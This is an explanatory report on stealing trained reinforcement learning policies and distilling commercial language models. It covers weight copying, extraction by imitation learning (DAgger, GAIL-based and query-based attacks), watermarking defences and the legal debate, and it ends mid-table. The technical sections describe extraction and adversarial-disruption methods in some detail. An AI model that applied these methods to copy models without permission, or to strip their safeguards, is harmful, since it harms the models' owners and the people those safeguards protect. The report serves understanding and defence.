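# Theft and unauthorised copying of trained reinforcement learning policies: how it is done, what it costs owners, and whether law and deterrence can protect them

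## Trained policies and the ways they can be stolen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) lists cooling systems, throttle valves in combustion engines and industrial robots among the things that such policies control.

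A trained policy can be very expensive for its owner to produce. Someone else can then copy the file of numbers that stores it or imitate its behaviour. Doing either without the owner's permission is usually called policy theft, though the law treats the two quite differently.

### States, actions and returns

A common first exercise in the field is CartPole, a task that goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole is attached by a hinge with no motor to a cart on a frictionless track, and the aim is to keep the pole up. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the manual page for a widely used version, gives the rules. At each step the agent (the system that follows a policy) receives the state, which is four numbers giving the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent then takes one of two actions, push the cart left or push it right, and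 receives a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. The total reward over the episode is the return, so a perfect CartPole policy has a return of 500.

In symbols, a policy is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, write the quantity to maximise as

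J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discounting mostly matters during training. To report how well a finished policy does, researchers usually just add up the rewards, and "return" has that plain meaning from here on.

The CartPole reward is the same whichever way the agent pushes, as long as the episode continues, so the training algorithm has to work out which pushes were right from many episodes that ended badly. Someone who can watch the finished agent sees a push that works in each state, which is the basic reason to expect imitation to take less work than training.

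Anyone who has a policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the code to run them has the policy. The weights can fit in a very small file. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), Chen, Guo and colleagues trained CartPole networks, most of which had two hidden layers of 64 units. With four inputs and two outputs, a plain network of that shape has 4,610 weights, which take up less than 20 kilobytes.

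### What goes into a commercial policy

A CartPole policy costs little to train because it only has to control a simulated cart and its reward takes one line to write. A policy for a machine that a company sells has to control a physical machine, and its reward takes more than one line to write.

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company developed one release of the walking software for Spot, its four-legged robot. Engineers trained the policy on more than a million simulations, varying stair size, terrain roughness and ground friction. The reward had separate terms for following navigation commands, staying upright and not bumping into things. The engineers then ran benchmark simulations of increasing difficulty, such as ever more slippery floors, and checked that the new policy did no worse in hundreds of situations that the old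 software already handled. Next, they tested it on a fleet of real robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell and the engineers could reproduce the fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios.

Building the simulator also takes physical work. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory that works with Boston Dynamics, ran drop tests to measure how a robot's wheels bounce, and modelled the power system from motor torque to battery voltage. It also varied masses and friction at random during training to allow for what the measurements missed. Even so, when Boston Dynamics announced its partnership with the institute in 2025, it counted the move from simulation to real hardware among the most challenging parts of the work.

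Tuning also adds to the cost of a policy. As and colleagues needed more than 100 training runs on three physical robots (an arm, a four-legged walker and a small race car) to find out which ordinary settings work. With some widely used defaults, a policy that had learned its task in simulation could lose the skill when training continued on the real robot. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that, for neural networks in general, the search for a good architecture, algorithm and settings often costs more than the final training run.

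Some of this is public. For example, As and colleagues published their code, so a competitor can use their recipe for free. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, observe that research policies for robots often come with open weights, and that the production versions are usually private derivatives, which a provider makes by adapting a base policy with its own robot demonstrations and its customers' task data. Where the base is public, a thief saves only the cost of turning it into the private version, which may be less than the cost of the whole product.

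A thief who takes the weights gets only one release of the policy. The thief does not get the simulator, the reward terms, the test fleet or the library of recorded falls, and so has a poor starting point for the next release. Spot's learned policy also works together with an older, hand-engineered controller, and the weights would be of little use without that controller.

### Two routes to a copy

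A trained policy can be stolen by direct copying, which means taking its weights, or by extraction, which means rebuilding it from its observed actions without the weights. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same distinction for machine learning models in general, using "direct model theft" for taking the stored model file and extraction for training a substitute on a model's responses to queries.

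The file may be stored in several places. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large pretrained models, distinguishes the model files, the robot's onboard software, and the systems around it, which include cloud servers, communication channels and software suppliers. An insider with access to any of these may be able to steal the weights. Direct copying is therefore mostly a matter of ordinary computer security. Its result needs little study, because a copy with the same weights and code chooses actions exactly as the original does, so its return ratio (the copy's average return divided by the original's) is 1.

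Extraction cannot recover the exact weights of a typical network from its behaviour alone, Jagielski and colleagues explain, because a great many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. In one common type of network, each unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit, including its constant term, and halving all the weights coming out leaves the network's output the same for every input. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. The most an extractor can hope for is one of these equivalent sets, so an owner who inspects an extracted copy should not expect to find the original weights.

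The routes overlap in places. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) counts side channels, meaning information that leaks from the hardware while the model runs, among the means of extraction. Jagielski and colleagues cite one such attack, in which researchers recovered an equivalent network by analysing the power consumption of the microprocessor running it. This matters more for robots than for online services because a robot's buyer has the processor on the premises.

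Some misuse involves no copying. Liu and colleagues consider a business partner who receives a robot policy as a hosted service, or as a sealed package that runs on site, and resells it under another name. The partner never sees the weights and trains nothing. To hide the policy's origin, the partner may smooth the robot's commands, delay them slightly or add a little jitter. The owner of a hosted service can stop this by closing the partner's account, but that would not stop someone who had copied the policy.

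### The beginnings in prediction services

Research on extraction took off with classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several categories. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, looked at companies that let customers train a model online and then charged for each prediction. These services returned a confidence value along with the predicted category, and that turned out to be a serious leak. For logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, the confidence p for an input x satisfies

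ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

where the vector w and the number β are the secret parameters. Each query gives one linear equation. If the input has d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for the entire model.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service in 70 seconds, using 650 queries. Copying decision trees on a service called BigML took longer, up to 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At the prices BigML then charged, 4,013 queries cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars. Each copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, so no company lost anything, but they did so through the services' real interfaces. Hiding the confidence values gave only partial protection, because the researchers could still reach over 99% agreement for several types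 of model with up to 100 times as many queries.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, extended the study of extraction to reinforcement learning. They described extraction as replicating a policy from its actions in response to changes in the environment, and pointed out that imitation learning, which trains a policy to act like a demonstrator, could already do this. Its developers mostly had human demonstrators in mind, but a trained agent can also serve as the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues made the same connection a year later and used it to build a full attack. The literature is still small, and a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes extraction attacks on such policies as limited compared with those on classifiers.

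### What a thief can reach, know and want

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Results from one threat model may have very little bearing on another, so the table compares the main ones. Particular studies assumed the knowledge and aims in the lower three rows, and other combinations are possible.

| What the thief can reach | What this yields | What the thief knows | What the thief wants |
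| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights, from a server, a device or an insider | The policy itself | Must have the code that runs the network and know what its inputs and outputs mean; can do without the reward and the training algorithm | To use or sell the copy; possibly also to search it for weaknesses |
| Queries with states of the thief's choosing | One action for each state | Very little, in the set-up of Zhuang and colleagues: no environment, reward, training algorithm or input ranges | To match the original's return |
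| The agent, running in its normal environment | States and actions over whole episodes | The environment, in the set-up of Chen and colleagues, but not the network, the training algorithm or its settings | To match both the return and the actions; also to prepare attacks on the original |
| A view of the agent, with no control over it | States, actions and rewards for Behzadan and Hsu; only movement for a camera, as Amir and colleagues point out | Behzadan and Hsu's observer has a replica of the environment but does not know the policy | To find weaknesses in the original |

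Different ways of observing an agent reveal very different information. A camera records how a robot moves, but friction, inertia and noise obscure the commands sent to its motors. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) calls this the Physical Observation Gap. The paper considers an owner trying to recognise a policy from footage, but a thief with a camera has the same difficulty.

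The rows correspond roughly to ways of selling a policy. A hosted service answers customers' queries. A customer who buys or leases a robot can run the policy in its environment from the first day, and may also reach the weights if they manage to open the machine. Most people can only film a competitor's robot on a public street.

Not knowing the range of a policy's inputs can make it harder to steal. This hardly matters for images, because pixel values are known to run from 0 to 255. But the inputs of an industrial controller may be temperatures, pressures or joint angles in unknown units. Even in CartPole the cart's velocity has no formal limit, and a thief who sent in random velocities would mostly learn how the original acts in situations that never arise. Zhuang and colleagues give two reasons why a thief might have to guess the inputs. The policy may be on a network, with its environment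 out of reach, or experiments with the real equipment may be too slow, too costly or too likely to attract attention.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the motive is economic, from reconnaissance, where the copy is a means of attacking the original. They also distinguish accuracy, which means doing the task well, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. The two conflict when the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to repeat errors that an accurate one would avoid.

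For a policy, the natural measure of accuracy is the return. Chen and colleagues combine both standards in one definition. An extraction succeeds if the expected total rewards of the original and the copy differ by at most δ and the expected distance between their actions is at most ξ, where δ and ξ can be set to any limits. The definition compares the two policies on the same sequence of states, but a copy running on its own produces its own sequence, so close agreement on recorded states does not guarantee a similar return. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues did let the copies run, which tests the performance that matters to a buyer.

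Someone who wants to use or sell the copy needs return and can ignore fidelity. An attacker has more use for fidelity. Small, deliberate changes to a network's input can make it act wrongly, and changes that fool a copy are more likely to fool the original if the two are alike. The likeness need not be great, though. The imitations that Behzadan and Hsu trained had not yet learned to balance the pole properly, and they were still good enough for working out how to disrupt the original. (To carry out the disruption, the attacker must also be able to tamper with what the original observes, which takes more than watching.)

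*From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) studies another aim of theft, which arises with commercial agents built on language models. The thief wants a weaker agent to finish the tasks that a stronger one can, without changing the weaker agent's underlying model.

### Why a policy is not just another classifier

A policy's actions affect the states it meets later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change which photograph comes next. Suppose a copy of a CartPole policy pushes the wrong way once, and the pole leans further than it ever did under the original. The thief's recordings contain no example of what to do there, so the next push is more likely to be wrong too. In an unforgiving task, these errors can build on each other until the episode ends, while in a forgiving one the copy recovers at the next step and the mistake has no lasting effect. Counting how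 many of a copy's actions match the original's is therefore not enough to judge how good the copy is.

Policies also tend to reveal less per observation than the prediction services of 2016, which gave out confidence values to many decimal places. A thief who watches a CartPole agent sees only "left" or "right", which is at most one bit of information and doesn't show whether the choice was firm or nearly a tie. Some policies also act partly at random, so the same state may lead to different actions. To compare two policies, Chen and colleagues therefore sampled 100 actions from each in every state. The handicap is smaller when actions are continuous. The policies that Zhuang and colleagues attacked output real numbers between −1 and 1, each of which can carry much more information than a choice between two buttons.

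For this subject, the most important difference between policies and classifiers is that several actions may be equally good in the same state. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of inputs, because each is wrong on only 1%, but two good policies need not agree nearly as often. When the pole is nearly upright, a push to either side will usually do, since the next push can correct it, so two policies could both score 500 while disagreeing in a large share of states. Chen and colleagues found that CartPole policies they trained separately with the same algorithm still had quite different action probabilities. A thief who only wants the return can therefore succeed without matching the original closely. If a suspect policy does share the original's arbitrary choices between equally good actions, coincidence is a less plausible explanation.

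## Three views on how to respond to copying

Some researchers and companies want to protect policies by helping owners recognise copies, which may allow them to take the copiers to court. Others think a lawsuit comes too late to help and would rather focus on preventing copying. A third group holds that much of what owners call theft is ordinary competition, which the law should leave alone.

People disagree mainly about extracting a policy from behaviour that its owner lets others see, since hardly anyone defends breaking into a server to take the weights. The dispute is strongest over commercial language models, where the practice is usually called distillation, meaning training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and nobody objects to that unless a competitor distils them without permission.

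### Trace and punish

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, made an early case for tracing copies. They wrote that guarding a policy's weights from someone who has the device in hand is "often impractical or disproportionately costly", and proposed watermarks instead, which the entertainment industry already used. A policy's watermark is a secret, recognisable pattern in its behaviour. A thief can still copy the policy, but the owner can later tell the copies from policies that other people trained independently.

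*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses a fingerprint, an existing quirk that copies share and independently trained policies lack. The paper assumes a thief who wants to make money, expects that someone may check where the policy came from, and alters it to hide its origin without giving up much return. If the owner can prove the origin anyway, the theft is worth less, so fewer people should attempt it. Owners therefore need "the technical means to identify the true ownership" of copies.

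A trusted, independent third party, which Tekgul and Asokan call a judge, carries out the check. The judge receives the fingerprints from the owner and runs the suspect agent without seeing its weights. The judge may alter what the agent observes, and may train fresh policies for the same task to make sure that the quirk is peculiar to the original. A thief could also forge fingerprints, so the owner should register the policy and its fingerprints in advance, with a time stamp. The check requires some authority that can make the suspect cooperate. A factory that runs a stolen controller in private has no reason to allow the test unless a court can order it.

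A watermark that shows up on camera would avoid part of that problem, and Amir and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose. They call the trained policy "a new form of intellectual property", but some of the uses they propose have nothing to do with theft. A regulator could check from the roadside whether a driverless car is running a certified policy. After a crash, investigators could use traffic-camera footage to work out which policy was driving, even if the car's logs had been destroyed or tampered with. These uses might make a watermark worthwhile even for an owner who never catches a thief.

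American developers and officials are the main advocates of punishment for copying commercial language models. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo on the subject. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China* reported that the responses under discussion included ways to hold foreign companies accountable. By September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were jointly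 accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which Beijing denied, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Unlike the watermark researchers, Anthropic identified the three companies mainly from internet addresses, account data and the infrastructure behind the traffic. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own services. This is good evidence of who sent the queries, but much weaker evidence of how far the finished model depends on the answers, which is what a watermark or fingerprint is meant to show.

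The developers also argue that copying is unsafe. Anthropic builds its models to refuse help with, for example, biological weapons, and thinks an illicitly distilled copy is unlikely to keep those safeguards. Just Security, an online journal, cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safeguards while leaving much of a model's ability intact. If that is right, copying can harm people who have no stake in the owner's profits, which is a reason to punish it even where it lowers prices.

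### Prevent

But punishment comes only after the copy exists. An owner cannot recall a file of weights that has reached several people, and a court order against one of them does not stop the others. The court may also have no power over the copier, which is usually the case in the dispute over distillation because the accused companies are in China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, considers a ban on abusing American services and concludes that "the Chinese companies will likely still do it".

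Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefly made the case for prevention in July 2026. He accepted that the public has reason to care about distillation, but said of solving it that "ultimately, there is a technical question". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that the company uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These activities suggest that someone is training another model.

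Anthropic does similar things and has also tightened identity checks for the kinds of account impostors most often set up, such as educational ones. It shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. One clear advantage of prevention over a lawsuit is that the owner can act while the copy is still in training. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign at that stage. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The resellers who supply such access replace banned accounts with new ones, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

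According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve. His forecast assumes that the copiers' methods improve more slowly.

All these defences suit a hosted service. A company that sells robots is in the position that Behzadan and Hsu thought too costly to defend. It also can't hide the robot's movements, because the customer paid for them.

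Protective measures make even a hosted service less convenient or less useful to honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies' efforts to prevent misuse of their models in general have had "mixed success", and that companies must balance prevention against easy access to their products. An identity check that stops a thief also delays honest customers. Hiding a prediction service's confidence values also deprives any customers who find them useful.

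### Permit more

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question the contracts in which AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model. The companies probably own no rights in that output, and some explicitly give the customer whatever rights there are. Henderson and Lemley compare them to a dictionary's publisher, which can't forbid readers to use the words they look up. They think that enforcing such terms would "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist", and they call the clauses against competition "noxious as a matter of public policy". They also find it inconsistent that companies which trained their models on other people's material, generally without permission, want to stop others from doing the same to them. When they wrote, some companies had suspended accounts for breaking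 the terms, but none had sought damages or an injunction.

They don't tolerate every use. They are "of two minds" about the result, because the same legal weakness leaves developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses such as making fake intimate images. They propose that legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Lambert bases his argument on what developers already do, writing that "distillation itself is an industry standard." His own institute's Olmo models are partly distilled from closed ones. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert mainly fears that a broad rule would in effect ban the Chinese open-weight models that American academics and small companies rely on, which would take at least six months to replace. But he condemns tricking a service into revealing what its developer meant to hide, such as the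 model's reasoning. He would call this "jailbreaking or abuse", and wants companies to be able to stop it.

He also relays an argument from the investor Kevin Xu that companies relying on distillation to stay close to the leaders may never learn the techniques needed to overtake them, so cutting them off could make them stronger in the long run. This is speculative, but it weakens the assumption that an owner or a country always gains by stopping a copier.

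Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, distinguishes most precisely between what to allow and what to punish. A distiller takes neither weights nor source code, and mostly receives the kind of answer any paying customer could get. He therefore locates any wrong in how the distiller gained access, for example by using false identities or evading a ban. He wants governments to help companies find accounts used in these ways, and to prosecute the people behind them where the facts allow. He opposes giving developers new rights over their models' outputs. He argues that the leading developers themselves learned from open-source software, published research and the general public's writing, and that a right to stop others from learning from their models would concentrate the industry further.

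Sokhansanj also doubts that distillation matters as much as its critics think. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. This comparison is suggestive but not strong, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and a few well-chosen queries may be more useful than many routine ones. Sokhansanj concludes that a government institute should study the question before Congress passes stronger measures.

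The accused companies have left much of the public reply to the Chinese government. Four of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the September accusations, ABC News reported. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had dismissed similar charges in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that they lacked "any actual evidence" and were a "double standard" because American companies distil Chinese models too. Some researchers elsewhere also said evidence was lacking when American officials accused Moonshot over its model Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. In September the ministry called distillation a "neutral technical approach", Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*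 for the state-run Global Times.

The ministry argues that Chinese companies did not depend on distillation and, separately, that distillation is normal. The second argument could hold even if the first were false, but it doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

These writers discuss language models and image generators, not robots. But someone who buys a robot under their own name and records how it moves has deceived nobody and evaded no ban. The buyer therefore seems to have done nothing wrong by Sokhansanj's standard, even if the recordings are used to train a rival's policy.

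### Where the views overlap and where they part

Many of the people and organisations above hold more than one of these views. Anthropic wants both better defences and action by policymakers, and it calls distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also separates authorised from adversarial distillation, and its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is meant to inform "technical and policy safeguards". OpenAI presses the government to act, while the company's president describes a technical problem. Henderson and Lemley, who take the permissive view, advise developers to rely more on technical measures and less on doubtful contracts.

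So almost everyone accepts some prevention. People disagree more sharply about whether the law should punish a copier who only observed, and their answers depend on six more specific questions.

1. How good are the copies, and how cheap are they to make? If extraction gives poor copies, or costs nearly as much as training, most owners need only worry about their weights. The answer may differ between small control tasks and commercial agents built on language models.

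2. Does protection benefit society? An owner's loss is partly a gain to the people who get a cheaper product. The case for protection needs some further harm, such as less investment in new policies or the spread of dangerous abilities.

3. Is prevention enough? Brockman is fairly hopeful about hosted models, and Behzadan and Hsu were not about devices in a thief's hands. Where prevention works well, owners have much less need of courts.

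4. Can an owner prove that a policy is a copy? Punishment depends on this, and so does the safety of honest competitors, who may have trained a similar policy on their own.

5. What does the law cover? Sokhansanj thinks that American law as it stands mostly doesn't treat distillation itself as theft. If he is right, anyone who wants to punish it has to argue for a new law as well as for enforcing the old ones.

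6. Does the threat of punishment deter copying? Tekgul and Asokan expect that owners who can prove theft will see less of it. Lambert doubts that penalties would stop companies in China, and a copier whom nobody can identify has even less to fear.

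## How closely a policy can be copied from its behaviour

The simplest way to copy a policy from its behaviour is behavioural cloning. The thief records states and actions while the original runs, then trains a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train a classifier on labelled photographs. The thief needs neither the reward nor a simulator. The copy tends to do worse once its mistakes lead it into states that the recordings don't cover.

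### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the copy, tested in states that the original visits, chooses a different action a fraction e of the time. The copy's return can then fall short of the original's by up to about

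e × T²

In a CartPole episode of 500 steps, a copy that matches the original 99.9% of the time has e = 0.001. The formula gives 0.001 × 500² = 250, which is half the maximum return.

A few mistakes can cause a large loss, depending on when they happen and whether the copy recovers. An error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps comes to half a mistake per episode on average. The loss is greatest if every mistake happens at the first step and ends the episode. Half of the episodes then score nothing and the rest score 500, so the average loss is 250 points. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the first one ends the episode, the average loss is about 107. If the copy recovers immediately, it loses at most one point per mistake, and the average loss is at most 0.5. The copy's accuracy on the recordings is the same in every case.

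A copier can do much better by asking the original for help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a copy made by behavioural cloning. The copy runs in the environment, and the original supplies the action it would have taken in each state that the copy reaches. The copier adds these answers to the recordings, trains again on everything, and repeats. The data gradually come to include the awkward states that the copy's own mistakes produce. The loss is then about

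u × e × T

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the CartPole example gives a loss of 0.5, where behavioural cloning could lose 250.

If one wrong action can be fatal, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of behavioural cloning. Also, e here is the error rate in the states that the copy visits, which may be harder to keep at 0.001 than the error rate on recordings of a good policy. DAgger still worked better than earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

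DAgger suits a thief who can run the task and query the original policy for its action in any state, such as a customer of a hosted policy who has a simulator of the same task. It wouldn't suit someone filming a robot on the street, who can't run the task or query the policy.

Later work has made behavioural cloning look less fragile. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trained copies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy by −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the action the original took. They assumed that one network chooses the action at every step, that the original always acts the same way in the same state, and that the copy's network is capable of matching it exactly. The loss of return is then at most of the order of

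T × log(N) / n

where n is the number of recorded episodes and N is the number of different policies that the copier's network could represent. The older analysis had T² in place of T. So to copy a task that lasts twice as long, with the same loss of return, a thief needs about twice as many recordings and not four times as many. If the original acts partly at random, the quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

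Foster and colleagues' experiments amount to extraction, though they weren't studying theft. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, recorded their behaviour, and trained copies to imitate the recordings. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of different lengths. The copies did not lose a larger share of the return as the episodes got longer.

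Robot policies are harder to copy in theory, because their actions are usually continuous and a copy is always at least slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot and its surroundings are stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves. This is because the copy's reactions to its own small errors can make them larger. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this to mean that a better training procedure alone can't solve the problem, and studies two other remedies. One is action chunking, in which the copy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time and so has fewer chances to react to its own errors. The other is to record the demonstrator in a wider range of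 states.

The exponential result concerns the worst case. Some tasks are much easier, such as the walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment, which also has continuous actions. I expect the second remedy to matter most for theft.

A thief who sends queries can test the policy in as wide a range of states as they like, while one who only watches is limited to the states the policy visits, and a good policy rarely visits difficult ones.

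### Attacks on CartPole

In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu tested how much of a policy's behaviour someone must observe to copy it. They copied three CartPole policies, each trained with a different algorithm, from 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 observed steps. A perfect episode lasts 500 steps, so the smallest set equals two perfect episodes.

The researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The copy first trains on the recordings, and one part of its loss pushes the estimated value of the original's action above those of the alternatives. It then practises in a replica of the environment and learns from the rewards. The researchers stopped after 100,000 training steps, before the copies became optimal, and reported no return ratios.

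In one test, a separate agent learned when to tamper with the original's observations and used the copy to decide which action to provoke. With about 6 to 11 interventions per episode, the originals lost between 478 and 491 of their 500 points. Copies made from 1,000 observations were nearly as useful as those made from 5,000. But this is an easy test for a copy. CartPole has only two actions, so the worst one is usually whichever the original would not choose, and the researchers assumed that every intervention succeeded.

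Their other, more demanding test was whether tiny changes to the input that altered the copy's action also altered the original's. For one original, they did so at 175 of the 500 steps when the copy was made from 5,000 observations, but at only 3 steps when it was made from 1,000. This rise suggests that copying helped, but how much is unclear, because the experiment had no independently trained policy for comparison and earlier work had found that such changes can also carry over between independent policies.

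Chen and colleagues wanted copies that matched both the original's return and its actions. They thought a copier should use the same kind of training algorithm as the owner, so the first step of their attack is to guess which one the owner used. For each environment, they trained 250 "shadow" policies, 50 with each of five common algorithms, and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each policy. They then trained a recurrent network, which is suited to sequences, to identify the algorithm from the actions.

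In CartPole, the network identified the training algorithm correctly 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for random guessing. It recognised one algorithm 99% of the time and another only 54%. The researchers split the sequences at random between training and testing, so the network had probably trained on other sequences from the policies it was tested on, which could have inflated the score. But accuracy stayed between about 72% and 80% on policies with different training settings or an extra layer, so the choice of algorithm does seem to affect a policy's behaviour in recognisable ways.

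The attack then uses generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the copy against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to classify states and actions as coming from the original or the copy. The copy trains by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the original's. Because the copy acts in the environment during training, it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning does not allow.

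Chen and colleagues measured the results only in CartPole. In the run they show in detail, the first attempt failed and the second matched the original's return. Fidelity was also high. For one original, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's in 97% of states (a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05, where 0 means identical). Separately trained policies were much further apart. The copies did not pick up a watermark that the researchers had put into some of the originals.

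Copies rarely reached a high return when the copier used the wrong algorithm. This may be specific to that method of copying. Foster and colleagues cloned trained agents by supervised learning, which doesn't require guessing the owner's algorithm.

The paper also contains a theorem that extraction is equivalent to imitation learning, but the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that the imitation algorithm already keeps the difference in actions below a limit ε, and that the actions on which the policies still disagree are worth less than δ, the allowed difference in return.

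The remaining condition is ξ ≤ ε, where ξ is the largest difference in actions the thief can accept and ε is the limit the algorithm guarantees. The inequality should be reversed. If the algorithm guarantees a difference of at most 0.10 and the thief needs at most 0.05, the condition holds but the copy may still miss the target. This error did not affect the experiments, because the researchers set the two limits equal. A more serious problem is that the theorem, like the definition, uses one fixed sequence of states and so leaves out compounding errors. The practical point, that imitation methods also work on somebody else's agent, does not depend on the theorem.

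The attack also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues admit that the imitation step is "comparable to training a new model from scratch", and a thief may have to repeat it. They say the shadow policies only have to be trained once. But they kept only shadow policies that performed above a set threshold, so the thief has 250 policies that do the task well before copying starts. Someone who only wants a working CartPole agent could use one of those. The attack makes more sense for a thief who needs a close copy of the original, or in a task where the original is much better than anything the thief can train.

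### Copying without the environment

*Stealthy Imitation*, a 2024 attack by Zhuang and colleagues, is designed for a thief who can query a policy but knows neither its environment nor its input ranges. The thief must therefore work out which states are worth querying before copying the policy.

The method assumes that a trained policy responds in complicated ways in the states it met during training, and that its responses far outside those states tend to be simpler and easier to imitate. If so, difficulty of imitation is a sign that the thief is querying the policy on the right states. The researchers tested this with 600 artificial guesses at those states for each of three tasks. The further a guess was from the true states, the easier the policy was to imitate there, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84.

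The thief describes the guessed states by a mean μ and a spread σ for each input, starting with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The attack then repeats four steps.

1. Draw states at random from the current guess, send them to the original, and record its actions.
2. Train a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the original's actions from the copy's.
4. Move the guess towards the states where the discriminator finds this easy, since the copy is doing badly there.

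For the last step, let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the copy. Each state s, with the original's action, gets the weight w = −log D, which is large when the discriminator is confident that the action is the original's. The new mean and spread are weighted averages:

μ′ = Σ w s / Σ w

σ′² = Σ w (s − μ′)² / Σ w

When the budget for this search runs out, the thief picks the guess under which the original was hardest for a fresh copy to imitate. The thief then uses the remaining queries, usually a million, on that guess and trains the final copy from scratch.

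Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah) and three tasks for a simulated Panda robot arm. The table gives average return ratios over five runs.

| Task | Inputs | Return ratio, 10 million queries | Return ratio, 50 million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 11 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D | 17 | 97% | 97% |
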